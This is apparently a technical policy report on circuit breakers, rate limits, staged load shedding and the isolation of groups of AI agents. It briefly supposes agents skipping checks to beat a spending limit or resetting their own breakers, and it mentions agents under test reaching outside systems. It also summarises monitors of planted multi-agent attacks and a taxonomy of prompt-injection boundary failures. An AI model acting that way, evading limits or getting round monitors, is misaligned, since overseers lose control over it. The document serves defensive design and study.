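Programmers used automatic cut-offs long before AI agents existed. When one program calls another over a network, programmers often put a circuit breaker between them, which is software that blocks calls after too many have failed. On a grid, a relay takes the measurement and a separate breaker opens the line. The software version does both jobs and usually controls reconnection as well.

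### Three states and four settings

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes the usual design. In the closed state, calls pass through while the breaker counts recent failures. If the count passes a threshold within a set window, the breaker opens and immediately rejects every call, so callers stop waiting and the failed service has time to recover. After a cool-down, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. If they all succeed, it closes and resets its count, but a single failure reopens it for another cool-down. Without the half-open state, every waiting caller could return at the same moment and overload the service again.

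The settings vary widely. The table compares the defaults Microsoft (2025) gives for its .NET platform with an example from Polly, a .NET code library. The agent example comes from *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS.

| Setting | Agent example | .NET default | Library example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that fail | 50% | 10% | Over 50% |
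| Window | 60 s | 30 s | 10 s |
| Fewest calls that count | Not specified | 100 | 8 |
| Cool-down | 30 s | 5 s | 30 s |

Suppose a group of agents calls a search tool once every three seconds, and the tool fails for ten minutes. With the agent settings, the breaker opens after 30 seconds, when failures make up half the window. It then tries the tool once every 30 seconds, so the tool receives about 30 calls instead of 200. The reduction would be larger if the agents retried each failure. AWS adds another trigger, five time-outs in a row, which could open the breaker sooner.

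The settings in the other two columns would not protect this group. It makes ten calls in 30 seconds and about three in 10 seconds, so it never reaches either minimum, and the breaker stays closed while every call fails. The minimums stop a breaker from tripping after one or two chance failures, and they suit services with many users. Ten such groups sharing one breaker would make 100 calls in 30 seconds, just enough to reach the minimum of 100. This supports AWS's advice to store the breaker's state where every agent can read it.

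Microsoft warns against sharing one breaker among several independent providers, because failures at one can block calls to the others. A cool-down that is too long makes the breaker reject calls after the service has recovered, while one that is too short keeps the breaker switching between states and slows its callers. Microsoft suggests starting with a few seconds and lengthening the cool-down to minutes if the failure persists.

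### When the tool works and the answer is wrong

Suppose an insurer's claims agent looks up a policy but opens the record of another customer with the same name and reports a limit of £50,000 instead of £5,000. The lookup succeeded, so the breaker's failure count stays at zero. The agents that assess the claim and write to the customer also finish without an error. Even if someone opened the breaker by hand, the trial call would succeed and the breaker would close again.

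An open breaker can also introduce false information. Microsoft notes that the breaker may return a default value instead of an error, and Microsoft's example serves stored answers while a database is overloaded. A person sees a warning on the screen, but an agent may pass the old value on as current. AWS advises notifying users whenever a fallback lowers quality. Agents would have to send that notice to each other along with the value.

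### Alarms that read the agents' work

To stop a plausible false answer, a detector has to examine what the agents produce. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to do this. After every step, the model reads the run so far and either lets the agents continue or raises an alarm that identifies the faulty step and the agent responsible.

The researchers collected 2,272 runs on coding, mathematics and web-research tasks, about half of them failures. They created some of the failures by planting an error in a good run. In the others, the agents went wrong unaided, and language models voted on which step was decisive. In the 332 runs kept for testing, the detector raised a false alarm in 4 of the 169 good runs (2.4 percent), while general-purpose models given the same job did so in 43 to 98 percent. The published scores imply that it raised an alarm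 in about 129 of the 163 failing runs (79 percent) and named the exact step in 97 (60 percent). It did worst on web research, probably the closest of the three to office work, with a combined accuracy score of 49 out of 100, against 77 for mathematics and 79 for coding.

With only four false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 6 percent. The test also had a much higher share of failing runs than a working system should. If 10 runs in 1,000 fail, the detector would catch about 8 of them and stop about 23 good runs, so about three out of four alarms would be false. The researchers also tried an outside benchmark, but it contains only failing runs, so it can't measure how often the detector would stop good ones.

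Venkatesh and colleagues tested their monitor, which measures how much each agent's activity helps predict another's. They ran 727 scenarios, 558 of them with a planted attack, on each of four frameworks, for 2,908 runs in all. At a threshold that gave false alarms in 5 percent of clean runs, the monitor detected 79 percent of attacks. It detected 61 percent when it could read only the agents' messages, and not their memory, tools and running behaviour.

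The monitor also raised a live alert within five turns of the attack in 74 percent of cases. The researchers calculated the 5 percent false-alarm rate separately, from the strongest signal in each completed run, so it may not hold for the live alert. They left the question of attackers who adapt to the monitor for future work.

Both results are good enough to justify trials, but not to let either detector shut down a large system without a person checking. Neither test measured what happens after an alarm.

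### Faulty outputs during the delay

The monitor took 1.5 to 2.7 turns on average to confirm a cascade, depending on the framework and benchmark. If one turn counts as one step in the earlier growth model with R = 1.5, each original faulty output has by then led to two or three new ones in the latest step. If the alarm comes four steps after the original output, the latest step has about five new faulty outputs, and the total across all steps is about 13, including the original. After five steps, the total is about 21.

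The time each check takes adds to this. Zhang and colleagues measured about one second per check for their model on a high-end chip, and 26 seconds for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most accurate of the general-purpose models. If agents take ten seconds per step and don't wait for the result, the slower model is two to three steps behind them. If they wait, each step takes more than three times as long. A small specialised detector is therefore the better choice even if a larger model could match its accuracy.

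The alarm doesn't undo anything. Outputs that other agents have already used remain in use until someone traces and isolates them.

### What a needless stop costs

A detector, like a relay, needs both dependability (catching real failures) and security (not stopping good work). Venkatesh and colleagues show one form of the trade-off between the two by varying how many turns the monitor waits for confirmation before it declares a gradual cascade.

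| Turns of confirmation | Attacks detected at 5% false alarms | Live alert within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 72% |
| 5 | 77% | 71% |
| 10 | 77% | 65% |
| Varies with the signal | 79% | 74% |

Among the fixed settings, longer waits catch slightly more attacks overall but fewer of them early. Engineers face the same trade-off in deciding how many beats an out-of-step relay should count before it splits the grid. The adjustable setting did better than any fixed one, but it would be harder for an inspector to check.

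A false alarm can also interrupt a correction. In one of Zhang and colleagues' mathematics runs, a checking tool reported that 13 did not match the right answer, 11. The checking agent reworked the problem and confirmed 11, but the detector flagged the mismatch as the decisive error. All three false alarms in mathematics followed this pattern. A detector that reacts to visible disagreement will tend to stop runs in which agents are checking their work.

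The harm from a needless stop depends on when it happens. A grid that meets the N-1 criterion can lose one healthy line with little harm, and a company can usually do without one letter-writing agent for ten minutes. But an agent halted halfway through a refund may have sent the money without recording it. Agents waiting for its reply may then start retrying, so the stop could begin a cascade. Designers can reduce this risk by halting agents only between complete transactions, though this delays the stop slightly.

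A simple rule gives the threshold. Stopping is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, M is the cost of letting a real failure continue and F is the cost of a needless stop. If only one alarm in four is real, M must be more than three times F. That probably holds for agents that make payments and not for agents that draft letters for a person to review, so one threshold for a whole company would suit one group badly.

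### Traders who sell before a halt

People who expect to lose access to something may act early, whereas a generator can't anticipate a load-shedding threshold. The best evidence comes from stock exchanges, many of which halt all trading after prices move by a set percentage. Investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt may sell before it, which pushes prices towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

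China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016. A 5 percent move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended it for the day. The 5 percent halt tripped twice within four trading days, on 4 and 7 January. Both times the market went on to reach 7 percent, and China suspended the rule on 8 January. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues) examines those two days. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which price swings grow sharply as the market nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supports the model.

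The US evidence is more favourable to halts. In March 2020, 15-minute halts stopped trading on all US exchanges four times. Prices fell faster as they approached the threshold, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, but the New York Stock Exchange reported that on three of the four days the market then steadied near that level. WFE, the exchanges' own trade association, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after reopening, but that buyers returned to the hardest-hit stocks. It concluded that the halts were stabilising on balance.

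Four days are a small sample, and price falls also accelerate in a panic when there is no threshold. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) still describes the halts as poorly understood. The magnet effect seems real enough to design against but too weak, at least in the American record, to justify having no halts.

A circuit breaker can prompt participants to rush to act before a halt only if they know how close the threshold is, stand to lose from the halt, and can act sooner. This applies to only some circuit breakers for AI agents. An agent calling a broken tool gains nothing by calling earlier, so an ordinary software breaker should not cause a rush. But if a model provider cuts off all its customers when their total load passes a threshold, each customer has a reason to send its agents' requests early, which raises the load.

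An agent that knows it will be stopped at a spending limit might also skip its checks to finish first. Stock-market data can't show whether agents do this, because traders are protecting their own money and agents mostly follow instructions. A company could test it by running the same tasks with the limit shown to the agents and with it hidden, then comparing their behaviour just below the limit. Agents don't need to know the limit, so giving it to auditors but hiding it from agents is an easy precaution, though agents that have been cut off several times could estimate it.

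A circuit breaker's side effects may also depend on what it measures. In the model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a trading halt triggered by how much prices swing has weaker side effects than one triggered by the price level. The nearest equivalent for agents would be a breaker that trips on how fast a count is rising, rather than on the count itself. British generators had relays that tripped on a rate of change in 2019, and many disconnected needlessly, so the idea needs testing before anyone relies on it.

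### What a requirement would have to fix

For technical failures, a rule can require breakers to measure the share of calls that fail, as counted by the tool or by software that the agents can't alter. The rule also has to set the measurement window and the minimum number of calls, because a breaker with too high a minimum would appear to comply but never open. False answers can't be measured so simply, so a rule on them would have to require a detector and specify how well it must perform.

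An auditor can check an error threshold by reading a settings file, but checking a detector requires a test on the company's own kinds of task, with planted errors to measure dependability and ordinary runs to measure security. To be 95 percent confident that false alarms occur in fewer than 2 percent of good runs, an auditor would need about 150 good runs without a false alarm. The company should repeat the test when it changes the underlying model. AWS already recommends injecting failures every quarter, outside the live system, to check that recovery works.

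The northeastern load-shedding standard counts stopping time from the relay's measurement until the breaker interrupts the current. For agents, the equivalent would run from when the measured quantity crosses the threshold until the halted agents can no longer change anything outside themselves. That includes waiting for calls already in progress, because a server may finish work that the caller has cancelled. A limit in seconds is easy to measure, but harm grows with each step, so fast agents need a shorter limit.

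A circuit breaker that stops calls to a broken tool can reset automatically, because a trial call shows whether the tool works again. If the breaker stopped agents because of a false statement, that statement may still be in a shared file when they restart, so a named person should have to find its source and record the decision to restart them.

Existing software allows manual control of circuit breakers. Polly lets an operator hold a breaker open until someone releases it, and Microsoft recommends a manual reset where recovery times vary greatly. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* describes a design in which an administrator can open or close the breaker by changing an expiry time in a database table. An agent with permission to write to that table could reset its own breaker. A rule should let agents read the breaker's state but not change it, and an auditor can check this by trying to change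 it with an agent's credentials. The person who authorizes resets should not have a deadline that depends on restarting. The auditor should also test automatic resets, since system settings led two British network companies to reconnect customers too early in 2019.

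## Rate limits and staged reduction of agent activity

A rate limit caps how many calls a caller may make in a given time. It applies all the time, so it can prevent some overloads, whereas a circuit breaker stops calls after something has gone wrong.

### The token bucket

Many providers enforce rate limits with a token bucket. Each caller has a bucket that fills with permits, called tokens, at a steady rate until it is full. These are not the units of text that language models process. Every call uses one permit, and a caller with an empty bucket has to wait. The refill rate limits the average call rate over time, and the size of the bucket limits the largest burst.

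Suppose an agent's bucket holds 20 permits and gains one per second. When the bucket is full, the agent can make 20 calls at once and then one per second, or at most 80 calls in the first minute and 3,620 in the first hour. Doubling the bucket's size adds 20 calls to each total, while doubling the refill rate adds 60 to the first and 3,600 to the second.

A limit can apply to one agent, to everything one owner runs, or to all the traffic reaching a service. A limit per agent stops an agent stuck in a loop. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic sets its limits per organisation and counts requests, input text and output text separately. Counting text helps because answering a one-line question takes far less computation than summarising a long book. Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter of its guide for engineers, calls the number of requests a poor measure of load and recommends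 measuring processor time instead.

### Why limits on single agents do not bound the total

Suppose 200 agents with the bucket above share a database that can answer 150 calls per second. Every agent can stay within its limit while the group sends 200 calls per second. If they all start with full buckets, they can send 4,000 calls at once, which would take the database about 27 seconds to answer. This could easily happen after an outage, because the buckets refill while the agents wait.

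Per-owner limits leave the same gap if they add up to more than the service can handle. In Google's example, a service with 10,000 processors gives four large customers limits that total 13,000. Google relies on its customers not all reaching their limits at once. That assumption is weaker for agents, which may react to the same event within seconds. Kumari reports in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that a single code upload to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software, can set off thousands of automated reads.

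Retries widen the gap between the calls an agent's rate limit counts and the load on the systems behind them. Suppose an agent calls a tool through a code library and a company gateway, and the tool queries a database. The agent, library, gateway and tool each make up to three attempts. If the database rejects everything, the tool queries it three times before reporting a failure. The gateway's three attempts raise the total to nine queries, the library's to 27, and the agent's to 81. The agent's own limit counts three calls, so only a limit at the database would count all 81 queries.

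GitHub had a retry storm on 17 August 2026, during an outage of almost eight hours. A new peak in traffic had overloaded network equipment in one data centre, and slow replies triggered a hidden retry bug in VS Code, a code editor. Requests to the service that issues login credentials for Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, rose from 7,000–9,000 per second to 70,000–100,000, according to GitHub figures reproduced in Pulsetic's *GitHub Status · History · Incident #6470* (2026). Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026) points out that engineers could not repair the editor on every user's computer during an outage. They had to refuse the requests at GitHub's end and then let them back in site by site. An agent that retries without limit would load a service in the same way, though this bug was in an editor and not in an agent's planning.

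### Back-off, retry budgets and admission control

With back-off, a caller waits longer before retrying after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. Engineers add a random amount to each wait so that callers that failed together don't retry together. Back-off spreads attempts over time but reduces their number only if callers eventually give up.

A retry budget limits the number of retries. Google allows three attempts per request and also stops a client from retrying once retries reach 10 percent of its requests. In a severe overload, the first rule alone lets traffic almost triple, while both rules together limit it to about 1.1 times its original level. If all four layers in the example above had a 10 percent budget, each original call would produce about 1.5 database calls on average, even if the database rejected all of them.

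tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, recommends a single limit for the whole chain, of no more than two or three retries per operation. Every layer then has to know what the others are doing, and the agent itself is the hardest to control because its language model may decide to try again in different words. A budget in the software that carries the calls works whatever the model decides. After the August outage, GitHub said it was applying retry limits and budgets between its own services, according to Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*.

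A service with admission control decides whether to start new work based on how busy it is. A language model needs more memory as its answer grows, so a server that accepts every request that currently fits can later run out of memory and have to evict unfinished work. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) simulated a server with and without a cap of five new requests per processing cycle. The cap eliminated all 2,232 evictions and raised throughput by 28.3 percent. The researchers picked five after trying every value from one to ten, so a server with changing traffic would probably gain less.

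Rejecting a single call can waste all the work an agent has already done on its task. The system in *CONCUR* (2026) therefore admits, pauses and resumes whole agents.

Ordinary rate limits don't account for the health of the service, and Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* warns that they may not stop a failure that has already begun. In its example, a service is healthy at 10,000 requests per second but starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting the load to 9,000 would almost certainly not stop the crashes, because most of the servers would already be down. If only a tenth of them still worked, the load would have to fall to about 1,000. Dropping a little traffic early may avoid this much larger cut.

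### A published order for dropping agent traffic

Some companies already drop traffic in a fixed order. Google gives every request one of four levels of importance. When a customer exceeds its limit, a service rejects that customer's requests at one level only if it is already rejecting all lower levels. Any further requests that a request triggers inherit its level, so a database several steps away applies the same order. Uber found in load tests that a similar scheme correctly dropped the less important requests and kept replies fast. In June 2026, GitHub was testing load shedding of low-priority database queries on 5 percent of its live traffic (GitHub 2026).

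On 26 August, a burst of events saturated a database behind GitHub's automation service. GitHub had no automatic scheme for such an overload, so engineers had to throttle incoming work by hand, according to its August report (GitHub, 2026). The first limits were slightly too high to protect the database. As it recovered, engineers raised the limits step by step. GitHub now plans to add an automatic breaker.

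Those schemes are internal to each company. The closest counterpart to under-frequency load shedding would be a schedule that a service publishes in advance, so that owners know which of their agents will lose access first. The example below is for a service that normally handles 9,000 calls per second and can handle up to 10,000.

| Stage | Trips when calls wait | Traffic dropped | Calls per second |
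|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | Calls without an identified owner | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2 seconds | Background agent work that can wait for hours | 3,000 |
| 3 | 3 seconds | Agent work that a person is waiting for | 2,500 |
| Protected | Never | People using the service directly, agents finishing a transaction, commands to stop an agent | 2,500 |

Waiting time is a good trip signal for overload because, like frequency, it changes faster when the shortfall is larger. Suppose the service loses some servers and its capacity falls to 6,000 calls per second. Each second, 3,000 more calls arrive than it can handle, which adds half a second to the wait. Stage 1 therefore trips after two seconds.

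Unlike a disconnected feeder, a rejected call still uses some capacity, because the service has to receive it and reply. The next table gives the total load after each stage, in calls per second, assuming that rejecting a call uses a fifth as much capacity as answering one.

| Stages tripped | No retries | 10 percent retry budget | Three attempts per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,200 | 8,220 | 8,600 |
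| 1 and 2 | 5,800 | 5,880 | 7,400 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3,800 | 3,930 | 6,400 |

With the retry budget, stage 2 trips about 2.7 seconds after stage 1 and brings the load just below capacity. With three attempts per call, the service is still overloaded after dropping every agent except those finishing a transaction, so a shedding schedule needs a retry rule. The result also depends on how much work it takes to reject a request. For a long answer from a language model, this is probably much less than a fifth of the work of answering, but Google notes that rejecting a simple lookup can take almost as much work as answering it.

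The service also needs a rule for readmitting work. In the example, the queue clears in about 100 seconds with the retry budget. If the service then readmitted all the background work while it was still short of servers, it would immediately be overloaded again. It should bring traffic back in small portions and in reverse order, as GitHub did by site on 17 August.

### Who loses service, and whether the order is fair

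A service can accept or reject each call separately, whereas a relay disconnects a whole feeder, so a service can protect essential uses much more easily. Rejecting calls should also cause smaller losses than cutting power, because a background job can often run a few hours later. Some of the loss still falls on people who didn't choose the agent, such as a customer whose insurance claim it was processing.

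The simplest way to order the cuts is by price. Google's Vertex AI, a service for running models, already sells standard, priority and flexible tiers. This has some merit, because owners usually know best how much a delay would harm them. But a charity's urgent request would then be cut before a rich company's routine one. A fairer schedule would set the stages by type of work and use price, if at all, only within a stage. Within a stage, the service could also follow Google's principle of sending overload errors to customers who exceed their agreed share. If there are no such customers, it can rotate the order so that the same owners don't lose access first every time.

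Owners also need to know when they have lost priority. *Beyond Training* notes that Vertex AI can downgrade a request to the standard tier and show this only in a field of the response. An agent would have to check that field to tell its owner.

### Owners who label everything essential

Google's engineers can mostly trust the priority labels on requests because they all work for the same company. When agents belong to different companies, each owner has a reason to label all its traffic as protected. A household can't do this on a grid because the network company chooses which feeders to disconnect.

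The best remedy is probably a separate quota for each class, which Google's system already supports. Suppose an owner sends 1,000 calls per second, of which 200 are urgent, and has a protected quota of 200. If the owner labels calls honestly, all the urgent ones get through. If the owner labels every call as protected, the service accepts 200 without regard to urgency, and only about 40 of the urgent calls are likely to be among them, so the owner loses by exaggerating. The service still has to set the quota, and owners will argue for larger ones, but they can settle this before an emergency.

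The service can easily check some labels, such as whether an agent has an unfinished transaction. It cannot tell whether a person is waiting for the agent's answer, but an auditor could compare a sample of calls labelled that way with the owner's records.

### What agents do after losing access

A lamp that loses power stays off until the power returns, but an agent that is cut off may retry, switch to another provider or look for another way into the same service. During the August outage, GitHub moved some traffic to a second data centre, where a retry storm followed. Agents can overload a backup provider in the same way, so a provider's schedule should allow for traffic from its competitors.

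The reply to a rejected call affects what the caller does next. In June 2026, a fault made GitHub answer some valid requests as if the user had not logged in, and connected apps repeatedly logged in again. When a service sheds load, its reply should therefore include the reason, overload, and how long to wait. GitLab (2026) includes a waiting time in its rejections. Google also uses a separate "overloaded; don't retry" reply so that other layers don't repeat the call.

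These replies help only if the software that receives them acts on them. *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (2026) finds that no existing workflow engine, the software that hands out jobs, links outside limits to the work it sends. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a program that sits between agents and a model provider, reads the remaining allowance from each reply and pauses agents when it runs low. This saves the capacity the provider would otherwise use to reject their requests.

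### Limits need an identified owner

A limit per owner works only if the service can identify who owns each agent. On 27 April 2026, automated traffic overloaded GitHub's search system, and up to 65 percent of some types of search failed. In its April report, GitHub (2026) traced the traffic to more than 600,000 internet addresses and concluded that someone had built it to avoid the rate limits. GitLab has set a limit of 60 requests per hour for each address that sends no login details, effective 19 October 2026. Under that limit, 600,000 addresses could still send 36 million requests per hour, or 10,000 per second.

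*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents identify themselves to websites. An agent that logs in would share the limits of the user it represents, so a user with 100 agents would divide one allowance among them. Anonymous agents would get a small free allowance, like a person browsing without an account. This seems better than banning them, since people have good reasons to read a public website without giving their names. The proposal also grades access by the purpose an agent declares, which is less reliable because its owner can declare any purpose. If accounts are free, an owner can also get 50 allowances by opening 50 accounts. Tying accounts to a verified payment method or a registered company would make this more expensive.

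Who can require identification depends on where the agents run. A company can identify every agent it operates, and a platform shared by several companies can require agents to identify themselves before they join. No central authority can impose this on the open internet, and Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the things that other controls depend on and that are still missing.

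Even a rough distinction between signed-in and anonymous traffic helps. On 8 June 2026, a flood of anonymous automated traffic caused errors for about 17 percent of signed-out requests to the affected GitHub pages. GitHub served signed-in users from separate machines, so they noticed nothing, but the flood did disrupt some customers' automated jobs that relied on the affected pages. GitLab applies its anonymous limit to automation that doesn't log in, even when it belongs to a paying customer, which gives honest owners a reason to identify their agents.

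A faulty rate limiter can cause an outage by itself. On 9 April 2026, a bug made GitHub apply one customer installation's limit to every user. Two incidents that day delayed about 84 percent of requests to start a Copilot agent session, with waits of up to 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. In September 2025, a faulty setting made another limiter reject every request it handled for 25 minutes (GitHub, 2025). Protection engineers would call both faults failures of security, as when a relay trips a healthy line.

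A trial can reveal some of these mistakes beforehand. GitLab scheduled two four-hour trials of its new limits, on 7 and 14 October 2026, so that customers could see how their software behaved before the limits became permanent. Grid operators can't easily rehearse load shedding this way, because a full test would black out customers. The operators of an online service could drop its background agent traffic for an hour with little harm, and would learn how many agents wait and how many keep calling.

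## Isolating groups of AI agents

A circuit breaker or rate limit can stop an agent, but other agents may already have used its output. At the insurer, if only the claims agent that opened the wrong policy is halted, two other agents keep working from the incorrect policy limit. Halting all three also stops every correct claim in progress.

Isolation is meant to stop only the work that a mistake has reached. It needs boundaries that engineers set in advance, a record of which agents used which other agents' output, and a way to cut off the affected part while the rest keeps working.

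### Boundaries fixed in advance

Engineers can isolate groups of agents by giving each group its own permissions, credentials (the keys and passwords that let it act), memory and network access. If groups share any one of these, a problem can still spread between them. In the AI Village, a false belief spread through a shared folder.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts published attacks and defences by the boundary that fails first.

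| Boundary | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| User and agent | A user's text overrides the operator's instructions |
| Agent and tool | A tool's reply takes over the agent's decisions |
| Agent and execution | An unsafe decision takes effect without a check |
| Agent and agent | One agent's message becomes an unverified command to another |
| System and environment | Text hidden in a web page gains the force of an instruction |

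Data that crosses a boundary causes a breach only when it gains more trust, authority, capability or permanence than the boundary allows. According to the survey, benchmarks for attacks through users and web pages are fairly mature, but research is less systematic on isolating agents from each other, checking actions before they take effect and repairing corrupted memory.

Narrowing permissions limits what a compromised agent can do itself. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent can pass on no more than its own permissions, and each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1. Suppose a chain of agents has a damage budget of 0.5 and has used 0.2. The next agent can open a customer record scored 0.1, but not a payment system scored 0.4, even if its permissions cover both. An attacker who takes over that agent faces the same limits, but how well they work depends on the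 scores that engineers assign.

Isolating a compromised agent doesn't limit what other agents do with its output. Another agent may read a false statement in that output and act on it with wider permissions, so isolation also needs a record of which agents used which outputs.

### How Airlock contains a fault

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, built and tested a system that combines boundaries, a record and a selective cut. Each computer that hosts agents runs a control program. The agents hold no passwords for devices or the message system, so their messages, shared files and outside actions must pass through that program.

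In one test of a smart-home service, a planning agent wrote a device schedule, and an assistant read it, answered users' questions and switched a lamp. A separate automation agent ran two other devices without reading the schedule. The researchers corrupted one schedule entry and sent an alert 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users. In a typical run without containment, 15 of the 81 tasks had used the bad data by the time of the alert, and the assistant had sent seven wrong lamp commands. It sent 13 more after the alert, the first 7.6 seconds later.

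Airlock handles such a fault in five steps:

1. Before the run, permissions narrow from parent to child. A child agent may do only what both its parent's permissions and the administrator's policy allow. Each permission names a type of action and a target, such as switching one lamp, and deadlines and quotas limit how long and how much the child can work.
2. During the run, each control program logs which task received which output, and a central coordinator links these logs into one graph. The graph also links successive turns of a conversation, because memory carries data between them.
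3. When an alert names a bad output, the coordinator follows the links forward to every running task and pending action that depends on it.
4. Airlock then cuts. Its default mode, full quarantine, pauses every affected task and blocks its outside actions. The other mode, the optimised cut, looks for the cheapest set of blocks that keeps the bad data from reaching any action marked as protected, where cost means healthy work lost. In the smart-home service, it withdraws only the assistant's permission to switch the lamp.
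5. The optimised cut can start with more blocks than it needs. Airlock lifts the extra ones only after every computer involved has confirmed its blocks and sent its log up to that moment.

The search in step 4 resembles a grid planner's choice of the cut with the smallest imbalance, but it also has to account for how long a block takes to work. Airlock assumes about 0.45 seconds and rules out any block that would arrive after the action it is meant to stop. When the researchers added a four-second delay, a version without this rule let a bad action through in one of 12 runs, while the full version never did.

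### Results against simpler controls

The researchers ran the same workflows with the same planted faults under LangGraph and under A2A, a Google protocol that agents use to hand each other tasks. The table shows the number of runs in which no protected action used bad data after the alert.

| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
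| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a saved state and rerun | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Rerunning the work in LangGraph repeated 25 outside actions, which would be serious if they were payments. Airlock did much better than either, with no failures in 42 runs, though so few runs can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 7 percent. Airlock's running times were within 8.5 percent of A2A's.

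Most of the benefit seems to come from tracing the data. In 54 other runs, a simplified version that blocked only the outputs and actions touched by bad data was clean every time and kept 94 percent of healthy work. The optimised cut clearly beat full quarantine only when affected agents kept starting new tasks and taking undeclared actions. In those cases it kept all the healthy work, while quarantine kept 54 percent. In ordinary workflows the gap was about four points and could be chance. A rule-writer might therefore prefer quarantine, because it is easier for an inspector to check that every affected task paused than to check an optimisation.

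The researchers also had language models prepare three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, using six set-ups that included Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. In every run with a corrupted booking, the model that read the booking accepted it. Gemma 4 and three commercial models took 75 wrong actions after the alert in 20 runs without containment, and none with either Airlock mode. When the fault was in the main plan, the assistant answered none of the six user questions under full quarantine and five correctly under the optimised cut.

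The earlier smart-home service shows the danger of keeping an affected agent running. When the late alert came, the bad schedule was already in the assistant's memory. The optimised cut stopped the lamp commands, but the assistant still gave about 33 contaminated answers per run and no correct ones. The researchers had not marked answers as protected. The list of protected actions matters as much as the cut, because an insurer that left letters off its list would stop its agents from paying false claims but not from sending false letters.

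### Where Airlock falls short

In the main comparisons, the alert identified the exact output that was wrong, which a real detector often can't do. Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which agents exceeded their permissions or time limits, typically in about 0.2 seconds. Airlock needs an outside alarm to detect a false statement from an agent that stays within its permissions.

If the alarm reports only a symptom, Airlock follows the links backwards to look for the source. In all 36 tests, it ranked the symptom first and the true source second, so it started containment from the symptom. This worked in the 27 runs where all the harm lay downstream of the symptom. It failed in all nine runs with a corrupted main plan, because the plan had also fed other branches. Starting from every suspect would fix this but would stop more healthy work.

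Airlock also failed when the researchers scaled it up to 63 agents. Only one of 22 runs was clean, because logs typically reached the coordinator 27 to 91 seconds late, but the coordinator never reported a fault as contained when logs were missing. The researchers suggest dividing the coordinator's work among several machines. An under-frequency relay avoids this delay because it needs no message from elsewhere. Large groups of agents therefore still need fixed boundaries that each computer can enforce alone.

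Zhan and colleagues exclude agents that try to evade the controls, and their guarantee covers only actions that pass through the control programs. Developers have disclosed cases, including one that Zhan and colleagues cite, in which agents under test reached outside systems in 2026, so companies need to test a boundary rather than assume that it holds.

### What a cut-off group needs to run alone

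A grid island survives if its generation can match its load. When Airlock cuts off a faulty group, the healthy remainder has to manage without that group's output. The figures for healthy work don't measure how well it manages, because they leave out tasks that bad data had reached. In the meeting-room test, the lobby agent was the best example of a working island. It followed a fixed schedule and never read the calendar, so it kept running after the calendar went wrong, while the affected rooms had no valid plan.

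Planners should therefore draw boundaries where agents exchange little, as grid planners do between groups of generators that swing together. Separating the insurer's claims agents from its letter-writing agents would leave the letter writers with nothing to do. If the boundary ran between its northern and southern offices instead, each group could handle a claim from start to finish, provided it had what it needed.

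Each office needs its own copy of the policy records, which becomes outdated during a separation. If 1 percent of policies change each day, roughly one claim in 1,000 would be handled using an outdated policy record during a four-hour separation. That is probably acceptable for small claims, and the group could hold large ones until it reconnects.

An isolated group also needs authority to act without its parent. Under Airlock's design, a computer that loses contact with the coordinator blocks new and pending actions once its lease (a time-limited permission) runs out. This is safe, but it is closer to a blackout than an island because work stops. A longer lease would keep the group working, but it would also let a compromised group keep its permissions for longer. A spending limit for each separation would cap the loss from payments. With a limit of £20,000, for example, the group could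 still pay routine claims for hours.

Finally, the group needs a named supervisor who can stop it and decide unusual cases, just as each restored region of a grid has an operator responsible for frequency. The supervisor must be able to reach the agents without using the links that were cut.

Only a company that runs every agent in a system can split the system at any point. Reid and colleagues explain that companies sharing a platform can't each do this, and that no central authority can do it on the open internet. Each company can still disconnect its own agents from everyone else's, so that is the one boundary it can always plan for.

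### Reconnecting the groups

Grid operators can compare frequencies before joining two islands, but no single measurement can establish whether two groups of agents are ready to reconnect. Someone has to compare the records each group changed while they were separated. For example, if both groups could pay any claim, they might have paid the same one twice. Assigning each group its own claims beforehand prevents this.

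Airlock can check part of this automatically. It lifts a block only if the remaining blocks keep the bad data away from every protected action. It doesn't repair an agent's memory, so an operator has to restore a copy from before the fault or remove the false entries.

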